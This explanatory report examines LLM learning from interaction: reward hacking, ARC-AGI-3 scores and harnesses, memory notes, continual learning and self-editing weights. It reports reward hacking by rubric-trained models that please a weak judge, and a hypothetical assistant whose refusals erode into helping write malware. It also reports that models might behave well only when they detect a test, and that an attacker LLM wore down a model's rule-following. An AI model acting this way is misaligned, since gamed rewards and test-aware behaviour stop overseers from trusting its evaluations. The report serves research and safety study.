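Suppose the pond robot's developers reward distance covered and calculate it from wheel rotation, which the motors already report. On a dry floor the calculation is accurate. On ice, the robot might average half a metre per second if it drives carefully enough to keep its wheels from slipping, covering 25 metres in a 50-second run and earning a reward of 25. At full power, its wheels spin at two metres per second but it moves at only a tenth of a metre per second, so it covers 5 metres and earns 100. Training will therefore make the robot more likely to use full power on ice, and more training will make it do so more reliably.

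Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have measured it in models trained with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on medical and scientific questions against a weak judge made large gains in that judge's scores, but the gains mostly disappeared when three stronger models checked the same criteria. The trained models had learned, for example, to satisfy only half of a two-part criterion. Using a stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. Where the rubric left out important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

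On the other hand, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training tolerates faulty rewards. Both findings could be right, because random and systematic errors have different effects. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random in a fraction q of cases, a good answer earns 1 − q on average and a bad one earns q. With q at 0.2, the good answer still earns 0.6 more, so training goes in the right direction, only more slowly. The wheel sensor's error, however, always favours the same behaviour, so training reinforces that behaviour.

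*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces much of the problem to reducing a complex aim to one number. It recommends several separate signals, which for the robot could mean adding the camera's view of the post. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the grading criteria at each training step, so that no single loophole earns reward every time. Silver and Sutton would let users' complaints adjust the reward itself, though they admit that this doesn't guarantee a perfect match with what people want. It also depends on someone noticing the fault, and while anyone standing by the pond can see the wheels spin, a patient may never find out that the advice was bad.

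Sutton's argument is strongest once the model is in use, because there is usually no reward then. Still, the instruction to drive to the red post is a goal, and the next camera picture shows whether the robot is any closer to it. Patel made a similar point about mathematics, where models break off midway, write that the approach was wrong and start again. Sutton replied that models do not change in response to what happens. An experiment cannot settle what counts as a goal, but it can check Sutton's claim by putting a model somewhere unfamiliar and watching whether it acts differently after a surprise.

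## Learning from interaction while the weights stay fixed

Sutton is right that a released model's weights do not change when something unexpected happens. But the model's output also depends on the context window. In symbols,

output = f(w, c)

where w stands for the weights and c for the context. As results accumulate in c, the same camera picture can lead to a different command at noon than it did at nine.

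Suppose the pond robot runs both wheels at the same speed and the next picture shows it has drifted left. The ice may slope that way, or the left wheel may grip worse than the right. To find out which, the model can turn the robot round and drive it back over the same patch. A slope would now push it to its right, but a slipping left wheel would still pull it to its left. If it drifts right, the model can write "slopes west, steer uphill" in the log, and that line can affect every later command. The model has then learned a fact about this pond from interaction, using the general knowledge of slopes and wheels in its weights, and it holds that fact in its context.

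Learning from interaction while the weights stay fixed is a harder kind of in-context learning than copying a pattern from a user's examples, because the model has to choose its own experiments. Until the summer of 2026, the best evidence indicated that LLMs were very bad at it.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

That evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move, so the model has to find out what counts as winning.

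The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that each consist of a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nothing on the grid moves until the player acts. The designers assumed that players understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things act with intent. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from text would help as little as possible. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

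Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are hidden, harder, and built on largely different rules. Half of them are for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each level, let h be the number of actions that a typical successful person used on a first attempt, and a the number that the AI used. The level's score is

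(h / a)²

with a cap that allows only a small bonus for beating people. Reasoning and running code do not count as actions. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught: in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that clears the first two levels as quickly as people do and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. If it took twice as many actions over those two levels, it scores 5%.

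ARC Prize says that humans score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. So people can solve all the games, but most individuals would score well below 100%.

AI systems fell much further short. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

### How the models failed

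The next releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it could reproduce a target pattern by turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

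Knowledge from training also hurt the models' play, because they mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, so it used its moves to test the wrong things.

In other games, a model got through a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character, which was wrong but happened to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model turned its mistake into a new rule, to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

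Opus 4.7 went wrong by settling quickly on a theory and sticking to it, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea among several others but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror and then went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's replays came from a special run that prompted it to explain itself, so they may not match its scored play exactly.

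In the spring of 2026, the strong reading of the argument looked plausible, because a model that wins a level but cannot use that experience in the next one is close to what Sutton described.

### What the harness threw away

By July the scores had begun to rise. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and, two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI's engineers were still puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games, and they give their explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026).

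This kind of LLM reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's harness showed the model its past moves and the short notes that went with them but deleted the private reasoning every time, so the model had to work out the game almost from scratch at each move. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. Each picture of the grid takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so the model could see only about the last 42 pictures, and some games run to several hundred.

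OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises older history when the context window fills up. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers it fair to use settings that any customer can use for any purpose, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

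Harnesses built for the benchmark can raise scores far more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, required the model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from about 13% with the same weights. The harness replayed low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result, which inflates the score somewhat.

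It is less clear how much of that improvement came from the harness's designers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, while on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. An engineer who has played the public games may build in methods that suit those games, so the better test is to run a general harness on hidden games.

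### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 hidden games for commercial models, using two general harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

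With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The amount of reasoning also had little effect on its scores, which ranged from 96.7% at the lowest setting to 99.9%, while under the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A model that keeps its earlier conclusions does not have to work them out again, so extra reasoning at each move adds little.

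Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the turn number, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player faces.

In a third harness, which let the model run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added the rules of combat, and then a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what had happened. Sutton objected that a language model makes no adjustment when the world surprises it. Astra's script is a direct counterexample, at least within one game.

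Learning this way uses a lot of computing. Astra needed less experience than a person, but its run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. In Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the results under the standard harness are much lower than the best official scores on ARC Prize's list:

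| Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller models still fail at ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on it, but 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the model sees worked examples and infers the rule. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and 78.1% on the same two tests. Part of the gap may come from the harness. But a model that can infer a rule from examples somebody else chose evidently can't always find one by experiment, and a model that lacks this second ability has to get it from training because it does not acquire it by playing.

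The high scores may overstate how widely the ability applies. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models had trained on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, because one model used the tests' colour code when the prompt hadn't included it. If the same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, the models would already have had good habits for exploring small grid games. They would still have had to discover each hidden game's rules by playing it, but those habits might help less outside such games.

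### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial can show what a key does. On ice, the same action can have different results. If the robot's sideways drift at a given speed has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres between runs, the estimate of its average drift after n runs is uncertain by about 20/√n centimetres. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 centimetres takes 16 runs.

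The games also wait while the model reasons, and the undo key can reverse many mistakes. A robot that is already sliding cannot undo its mistake and has little time to think. Every game also has a definite way to win, though the player has to find it. Astra's results therefore show that LLMs can learn from acting, but they provide little evidence about how well an LLM would learn where outcomes are noisy and mistakes are final.

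### What a context window loses

Even a single task can fill the context window. Each picture of the grid takes 4,096 tokens, so a window of two million tokens, among the largest available in early 2026, holds fewer than 500 pictures. In one of the games, Astra was still taking notes at picture 708. The harness eventually has to delete or summarise some of the context.

Summaries lose facts. Tablan cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in a model's context and silently dropped rules about how the model should behave. Compaction still helped in ARC-AGI-3, probably because a game's rules fit in a few lines, so a good summary can leave out nearly everything else. A robot that has to remember forty weak spots in the ice needs the location of each one, so a summary that says "avoid thin patches" is nearly worthless.

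One alternative is to keep the whole record outside the context window and let the model search it. The Duke harness did this by letting the model write code to pull facts out of its past moves. Faisal reports that work by Alexis Fox and co-authors on the same idea won the 2026 ARC Prize for best paper.

Another approach is to have the model write down only what it has established. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that outlast any one context window. Saving the rejected guesses should help with GPT-5.5's tendency to return to ideas that had already failed. The system ran on an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours, without internet access or training on the test games, and scored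 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

All of this learning happens within one run. ARC-AGI-3 never tests whether a model can apply what it learned in one game to another, and two copies of a model playing the same game at the same time do not share what they learn. A second robot on the pond would therefore repeat the first one's mistakes unless the harness saved something that both could load.

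### Notes that outlast the task

In July 2026, Tablan measured how much such a store helps on 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank. In each task, an LLM talks to a simulated customer and edits a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up exactly right. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 policy documents that the model can search. Even the best models solve only about a quarter of the tasks on a single try.

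The main model was Mistral Large, whose weights did not change. It attempted every task four times under each of three conditions. In the first, it kept nothing between attempts. In the second, which Tablan calls experience, it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote itself a rule for what to do in a given situation. After a failure it could record only what to avoid, since it had not been given the right answer. In the third, called instruction, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

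Without memory, the model succeeded in 6.4% of its 388 attempts. It succeeded in 10.3% with experience and 17.0% with instruction. All three conditions started at about the same level, with five to nine successes in the first round. By the fourth round, the number of successes had risen to 14 with experience and 23 with instruction.

Of the 84 tasks the model never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with instruction and only five with experience. But once it had solved a task, it was more likely to solve it again on the next round with experience (88%) than with instruction (65%). A model working from its own successes stores what it already knows how to do. A correction can give it a rule it could not have found itself, but it must then recognise when the rule is relevant and apply it.

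The experience condition is closer to what this report means by learning from interaction, and its gain was modest, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Much of the store's value came from telling the model the answer afterwards. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with instruction, but Tablan did not test it with experience alone.

The notes helped when a task was repeated but did little for a new task, even in the same bank. The model tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks its store already held lessons from the earlier ones. Its success rate on first attempts was still about the same as without memory. Tablan attributes this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The customer's words differ on every attempt, so the store is more than a list of answers, but the study does not show that the learning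 carries over to new kinds of work.

The feedback in the study was also always correct, which it would not be in a real bank, and Tablan's company makes the memory system. One finding is harder to attribute to favourable conditions. When Mistral Large read notes written by Sonnet 5, its success rate was 28.9%, much higher than with its own notes. Sonnet 5 also improved, to 31.4%, when it read Mistral's. Copies of a model, or different models, can therefore share a store of notes, so the second robot on the pond could use what the first one recorded.

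### Choosing real experiments

Materials and time limit the number of attempts in a laboratory more than in software such as bank databases and grid games. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which an LLM chose real laboratory experiments. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, rather than in living cells.

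GPT-5 chose the mixtures and sent the designs to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. As R&D World explains, robots measured out the liquids, kept them at the right temperature, measured the fluorescence and returned the data. GPT-5 then analysed the results, formed new hypotheses and designed the next round. Over six months, with little human intervention, the work covered more than 36,000 different reactions on 580 plates in six rounds, according to AINews' *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%*.

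SynBioBeta reports that the ingredients for one gram of a standard test protein cost $422, compared with a previous best of $698. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% increase in yield per litre.

The mixtures were new, so nobody could have looked up the results, and the model used results from earlier designs to make later ones. In a plain sense, it learned from the physical world. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's reasoning and how much came from trying 36,000 mixtures, some of which would probably have beaten the old recipe anyway. The model also had only six rounds, which gave it five chances to revise its ideas, with thousands of measurements to go on each time. This suits chemistry, where a plate holds dozens of reactions at once, but a robot on ice gets one result at a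 time and needs to revise after nearly every one.

### Which reading of the third premise survives

Astra's games show that models can keep what they learn from experience for the length of a task, even though their weights do not change in use. The failures in the spring looked like an inability to learn, but at least for the later models, much of the trouble came from a harness that deleted what they had worked out.

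If "keep" means from one task to the next, the premise holds for a bare model but is weaker for one with a store of notes. With notes, the model retains what someone arranged to save, provided it can put the lesson into words or code and find the note when it matters. The bank study suggests that notes work well for situations that recur and much less well for new ones. They also work poorly for tasks that need fast, fine control, because after reading a note such as "ease off before the left wheel slips", the model must still work out how much to ease off and when.

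Saved notes can also go out of date. The note "slopes west" will still be true tomorrow, but "stops within two metres at half speed" may be false after a night of frost. A robot that trusts the outdated note could end up in the snowbank, a mistake that a robot with no memory would have avoided.

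## Changing the weights after deployment

Notes store fine control poorly. A driver who has crossed the pond every day for a month eases off by the right amount without looking anything up, and a model whose weights never change with experience has no good way to keep that kind of skill. Written lessons also take up space in the context window. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave small LLMs a growing list of lessons from text games. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the list filling up the window.

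Continual learning would put such lessons into the weights during use. Some of its advocates argue that models would need it however much they are trained before release.

### The big world argument

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call their version the big world hypothesis. As they explain it on the Sequoia Capital podcast, the world is vastly more complex than any learner in it, if only because it contains many other learners. Every model of the world therefore has to be an approximation. The best approximation fits the part of the world the learner is in, and it has to change when the learner moves or its surroundings change.

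The pond robot's network cannot store exactly how every tyre behaves on every kind of ice. It could store a rough average for all ice or an accurate description of this pond. The accurate description works better here, but it will be wrong on the next pond. A larger network would have a better average, but it still wouldn't be exact for every kind of ice.

Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of how the body is positioned. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet. The example shows why notes are not enough, since a person could write down "watch your feet" on the first day and still need years of practice. It is weaker as an argument against retraining a model from time to time, since developers could do that many times in three years.

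In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who belong to the same research community in Alberta, list four ways in which a system's surroundings change after release. The system's own actions change them, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Machines wear out and seasons change. The people in charge revise the system's goals. It also meets situations that its training didn't cover. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement loses accuracy as its joints wear. In a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

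Behdin and colleagues limit their argument for changing the weights after deployment to systems that cannot reach the best possible policy and that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release. A checkers program that has solved the game, for example, has nothing left to learn. They grant that learning is also impossible without any such signal.

The argument shows that a learner in a changing world has to keep adjusting, but not that it has to adjust its weights. Behdin and colleagues accept that updating the context can in principle count as continual learning, but leave open whether a finite context window is enough.

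### How new training damages old skills

A network with two weights is enough to show the main obstacle. Suppose the robot predicts its stopping distance in metres, at a fixed speed, as

distance = a + b × ice

where "ice" is 1 on ice and 0 on a dry floor. It has trained only on a dry floor, where it stops in 1 metre, so a = 1 and b = 0. On the pond it takes 5 metres to stop, which makes the error 4. Ordinary training moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the prediction, and on ice the two weights have equal influence. Repeated training on ice therefore raises both by 2, to a = 3 and b = 2. The prediction for ice is now correct, at 3 + 2 = 5. But the prediction for the dry floor has gone from 1 metre to 3, although nothing about the floor has changed.

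The values a = 1 and b = 4 would have fitted both surfaces. Training did not find them because every example came from the ice, so the data gave no reason not to raise a. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. An LLM has billions of weights, many of which contribute to several abilities, and Javed says that updating the whole model on a single new example damages what it already knew. Mixing in examples from the dry floor would have prevented the forgetting here, but a system in use has a single stream of experience, and its old training data may be unavailable or too large to revisit.

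Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". Part of the proposed cure is to give every weight its own step size, a number that sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. If a moves only a hundredth as far as b, the same training on ice ends near a = 1.04 and b = 3.96, and the prediction for the dry floor is off by only 4 centimetres. The hard part is knowing which weights to protect. The network has to learn the step sizes along with the weights, so Javed expects that developers would have to train a new LLM from scratch rather than add the method to an existing one.

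A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. For example, a unit whose input is 2x − 1, where x is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, responds to readings above 0.5. If later training changes its input to 2x − 3, it outputs zero for every possible reading. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the network's predictions, so training no longer adjusts them and the unit keeps outputting zero. Such units can accumulate as a network trains on many tasks, which leaves fewer working units for the next one.

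In Sutton's more general description of the loss, the random weights at the start of training give the network a variety of units to build on, and long training uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and co-workers published in *Nature* in 2024, restores it by repeatedly giving a few little-used units fresh random weights during otherwise ordinary training. The silent unit might get the new input 1.5x − 0.5, so that it responds to readings above a third. Training then strengthens or weakens the unit's effect depending on whether it helps.

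For LLMs this is still a research plan. Sutton hopes that Oak Lab will combine the two remedies within a couple of years.

### Pooling experience from many users

Developers already work around forgetting in a cruder way, by collecting experience from many users before changing the weights. Cursor Tab, a code completion model that Javed accepts as a case of continual learning, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Behdin and colleagues. Its reward depends on how programmers respond to its suggestions. Cursor releases a version, gathers responses for one and a half to two hours, updates the weights and releases again. The cycle must be short because the training method needs responses to the current version's suggestions, so each update makes the earlier data stale.

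The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same earlier version, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly learned when not to interrupt. This is still learning from interaction that changes the weights, and recorded code could not have shown which suggestions annoy people.

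Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers with riders using a reinforcement learning system that keeps updating its estimates from the results of real trips. Lyft's researchers credit it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The system learns from physical events that it partly causes, since each match sends a driver to a different part of the city, but it is not an LLM.

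Javed objects to pooling because someone who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with 100,000 other people. A fleet of robots on similar ice would benefit from pooled updates, but a robot with a bent axle would not learn much about its own axle from them. Giving every user a separate copy of a large model would solve this, but would lose the savings that come from serving many people with one set of weights.

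### Which method suits which change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open LLM with eight billion weights. Two methods changed only the text the model received. GEPA rewrites the instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of tips. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the weights on correct answers. A variant, SDFT, also pulled the model towards its own earlier outputs to guard against forgetting. GRPO, a form of the reinforcement learning described earlier, compares several attempts at the same task. The other three were another weight-training method and two ways of compressing context.

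The researchers applied the methods in stages, and after each stage tested the model on earlier and later material as well as on what it had just learned. They did this for three kinds of change, and ran a smaller experiment on a fourth with larger models alongside the 8B one:

| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated skills, one after another | SDFT finished at or above its starting level on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of it during biology training |
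| Facts on Wikipedia, over four monthly snapshots | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average and kept unchanged facts | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Signs in company filings that a share price will rise or fall, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62% on later years, from a start near 50% | GRPO got worse on both past and later years |
| A web mail application, altered by the model's own earlier actions | An ACE playbook took a 32B model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step tasks | Success fell close to zero on ten-step tasks |

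No method did well on every kind of change, because a technique that helps with one can hurt with another. Training a model to stay close to its earlier outputs protects old skills, but makes it harder to correct a fact that is no longer true. Reinforcement learning corrected facts well when each answer was clearly right or wrong, but did poorly when the reward was noisy, as with share prices. A robot on ice would face both outdated facts and noisy feedback, because its braking distance may have changed since yesterday and no two slides are quite alike.

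In the mail application, SFT raised the 8B model's score on three-step tasks from zero to 40.0%, but it trained the model on successful runs by a stronger model rather than on its own experience. The main comparison also used a single small model with its reasoning mode switched off. The weak results for text-only methods may not apply to larger models, which make better use of notes, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

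### From written lessons to weights

Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, combined notes with weight changes. In the first stage of their method, an LLM plays a game and writes down general lessons from the record of play. In the second, training moves those lessons into the weights. The teacher in this training is a copy of the same model with the lessons in its context window, and the student is the model without them. The student writes a response, and at each token the procedure adds up, over the possible next tokens,

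student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total. Suppose that at some point the student gives "brake" a probability of 0.1 and "keep going" 0.9, while the teacher, which has the note about sliding, gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The total is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3), or about 0.79, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The updated model then plays again, writes new lessons and repeats the cycle.

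In one of the games, Frozen Lake, the player must cross a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes. The prompt leaves out the rules. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 7.3% of new maps without lessons, 23.8% with its own lessons in context, and 31.1% after training, without the lessons in context. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, a 4B model's success rates under the same three conditions were 7.5%, 18.2% and 21.4%. Training on raw records of play instead of lessons gave a success rate of 7.8%.

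The training also did little damage to other abilities. The 1.7B student's score on an unrelated instruction-following test stayed close to its original level, but clearly declined when the researchers instead trained the model on responses written by the teacher. As with DAgger, the learner benefited from being corrected in situations it had reached itself.

The models and games are very small, and success on fewer than a third of the maps is not impressive. The method matters more than the scores, because it needs no reward. Sutton complains that released models get no signal of whether an action was right. Here, a plain description of what happened ("fell into a hole") was enough to improve the weights.

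A deployed model also gets each situation only once, so it cannot hold the same conversation eight times and compare the results, as GRPO requires. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system for this case that stores each attempt with its reward and reuses both in several rounds of training while the model keeps working. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones.

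In one test, Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complicated rules while another LLM tried to persuade it to break them and adapted its attacks as the defender improved. The model went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Without learning, it followed the rules 27.2% of the time. With earlier examples in its context window, it did slightly worse, at 24.1%. The best form of weight training, which used written feedback as well as the reward, raised this to 75.2%, and to 61.2% on scenarios the model had not yet seen. Its performance on earlier scenarios also fell by only 4.2 points, compared with 8.9 for the model that relied on its context.

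With one of the other training methods, reusing each attempt for longer improved results up to 25 updates. At 50, training became unstable because the attempts came from a version of the model that no longer resembled the current one. The experiment also provided a clear reward throughout, and some of the researchers work for the company developing the system. Still, it is good evidence that a small model can learn lastingly from one pass through a hundred situations.

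### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Liu and a team from several American universities let an LLM change its own weights without any training procedure. The model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, received its own graded answers to math practice problems. It could read and overwrite its weights through code, and run itself up to 20 times to test a change. At the end of a session, the software tested the edit once on practice problems the model had never had access to, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

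One type of edit weakens a single direction in the network's internal activity. To find the direction, the model computed the average difference between its activity on answers that it finished and its activity on answers that ran out of space. It then reduced one layer's output along that direction by 5%. For example, if the output were (3, 4) and the direction were the first coordinate, the new output would be (2.85, 4). In an early session, this edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

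A later series of eight sessions produced a larger gain, though the model withdrew its edit in five of them. The best edit increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, which raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the series is closer to eight separate attempts than to cumulative learning.

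The gain also came from reducing a particular fault. The original model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit made this less frequent but stored no new knowledge in the weights. Smaller versions could not achieve even this improvement. One with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

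Fan, He and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, moved the idea closer to robots in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*. Their 27B agent did household tasks in a text-only simulation. Between periods of work, in phases the researchers call nights, it edited its own weights. Each night started from the weights left by the previous one. The agent kept one edit in four nights. It then completed 45.2% of new runs of tasks it had not practised, compared with 41.6% for the unedited agent.

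The problem was again the length of the replies. In the agent's practice record, 1,366 of 4,418 steps produced no action because the reply reached its 512-token limit first. The edit reduced such steps from 45.9% to 39.5% on the test tasks, and producing it took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor. This is lasting improvement from an agent's own record of acting, so it counts against the strong reading of the argument. But the agent learned to stop deliberating sooner, and a robot also has to learn physical facts, such as how far it slides.

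### Tests that go out of date

No leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) described the technique as some way off for the most advanced models, and the November papers on self-editing still treat fixed weights as the norm. Laboratories release new versions instead, sometimes quickly, as when OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months.

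If the weights kept changing, the reports and approvals that refer to one exact set of weights would go out of date, and the model could also become less safe. The Oxford Martin essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help write malware. Some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to accept that reply and help, even though nobody has attacked it. Nothing in the network separates the weights behind its refusals from the weights behind its skills, so ordinary forgetting could also weaken the refusals.

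Frequent updates make this worse. A model updated as often as Cursor Tab goes through 12 to 16 versions a day, so by the end of a two-week safety assessment, the version tested would be 168 to 224 updates old.

When a model is tested continuously, the tests become part of the experience it learns from, and it may learn to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. The self-editing experiments avoided part of this problem by not letting the model learn from the final test problems, but those problems measured accuracy, not safety.

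Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed models are not safe either, since they get worse as the world changes or need people to step in. Their argument is convincing for a robot with worn joints, and the experiment by Fallah and colleagues supports it in one respect. An adaptive attacker cut the fixed model's compliance with its rules from 54.3% to 27.2%, and only updating the weights brought it back up. But that model was rewarded for following its rules. Updating the weights in the same way with a reward for pleasing users could produce the drift that the Oxford Martin essay describes.

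Lyft's researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company switched repeatedly between the old and new systems to compare them before adopting the new one everywhere. Behdin and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring throughout a system's life, with a fixed policy ready to take over. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how much a model may change between tests and logging what it has learned. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, though researchers do not yet have tools to track them through millions of updates.

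It also proposes keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that hold safety behaviour. An adapter partly does this, because an operator who notices a problem can remove the adapter and get back exactly the model that the testers approved. But while the adapter is in place, it can change how the whole model behaves, including what the model refuses to do.

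## How much experience learning takes

Whether a robot keeps its lessons in notes or in its weights, it first has to gather the experience. The fourth premise is that LLMs need far more experience than physical work can supply. The quantity in dispute is sample efficiency, and a comparison of two learners takes the form

efficiency of A relative to B = experience B needs / experience A needs

for the same level of performance. The ratio depends on what one counts and on when the counting starts. Suppose a visiting driver and the pond robot each need 20 crossings before they reach the red post reliably. Counted in crossings, they are equally efficient. If the robot's model reasons for ten minutes before each crossing and the driver sets off at once, the driver is far more efficient in hours. The driver also arrived with years of practice on other roads, and the model with trillions of tokens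 of text, so including earlier learning changes the answer again.

### Words, bytes and other units

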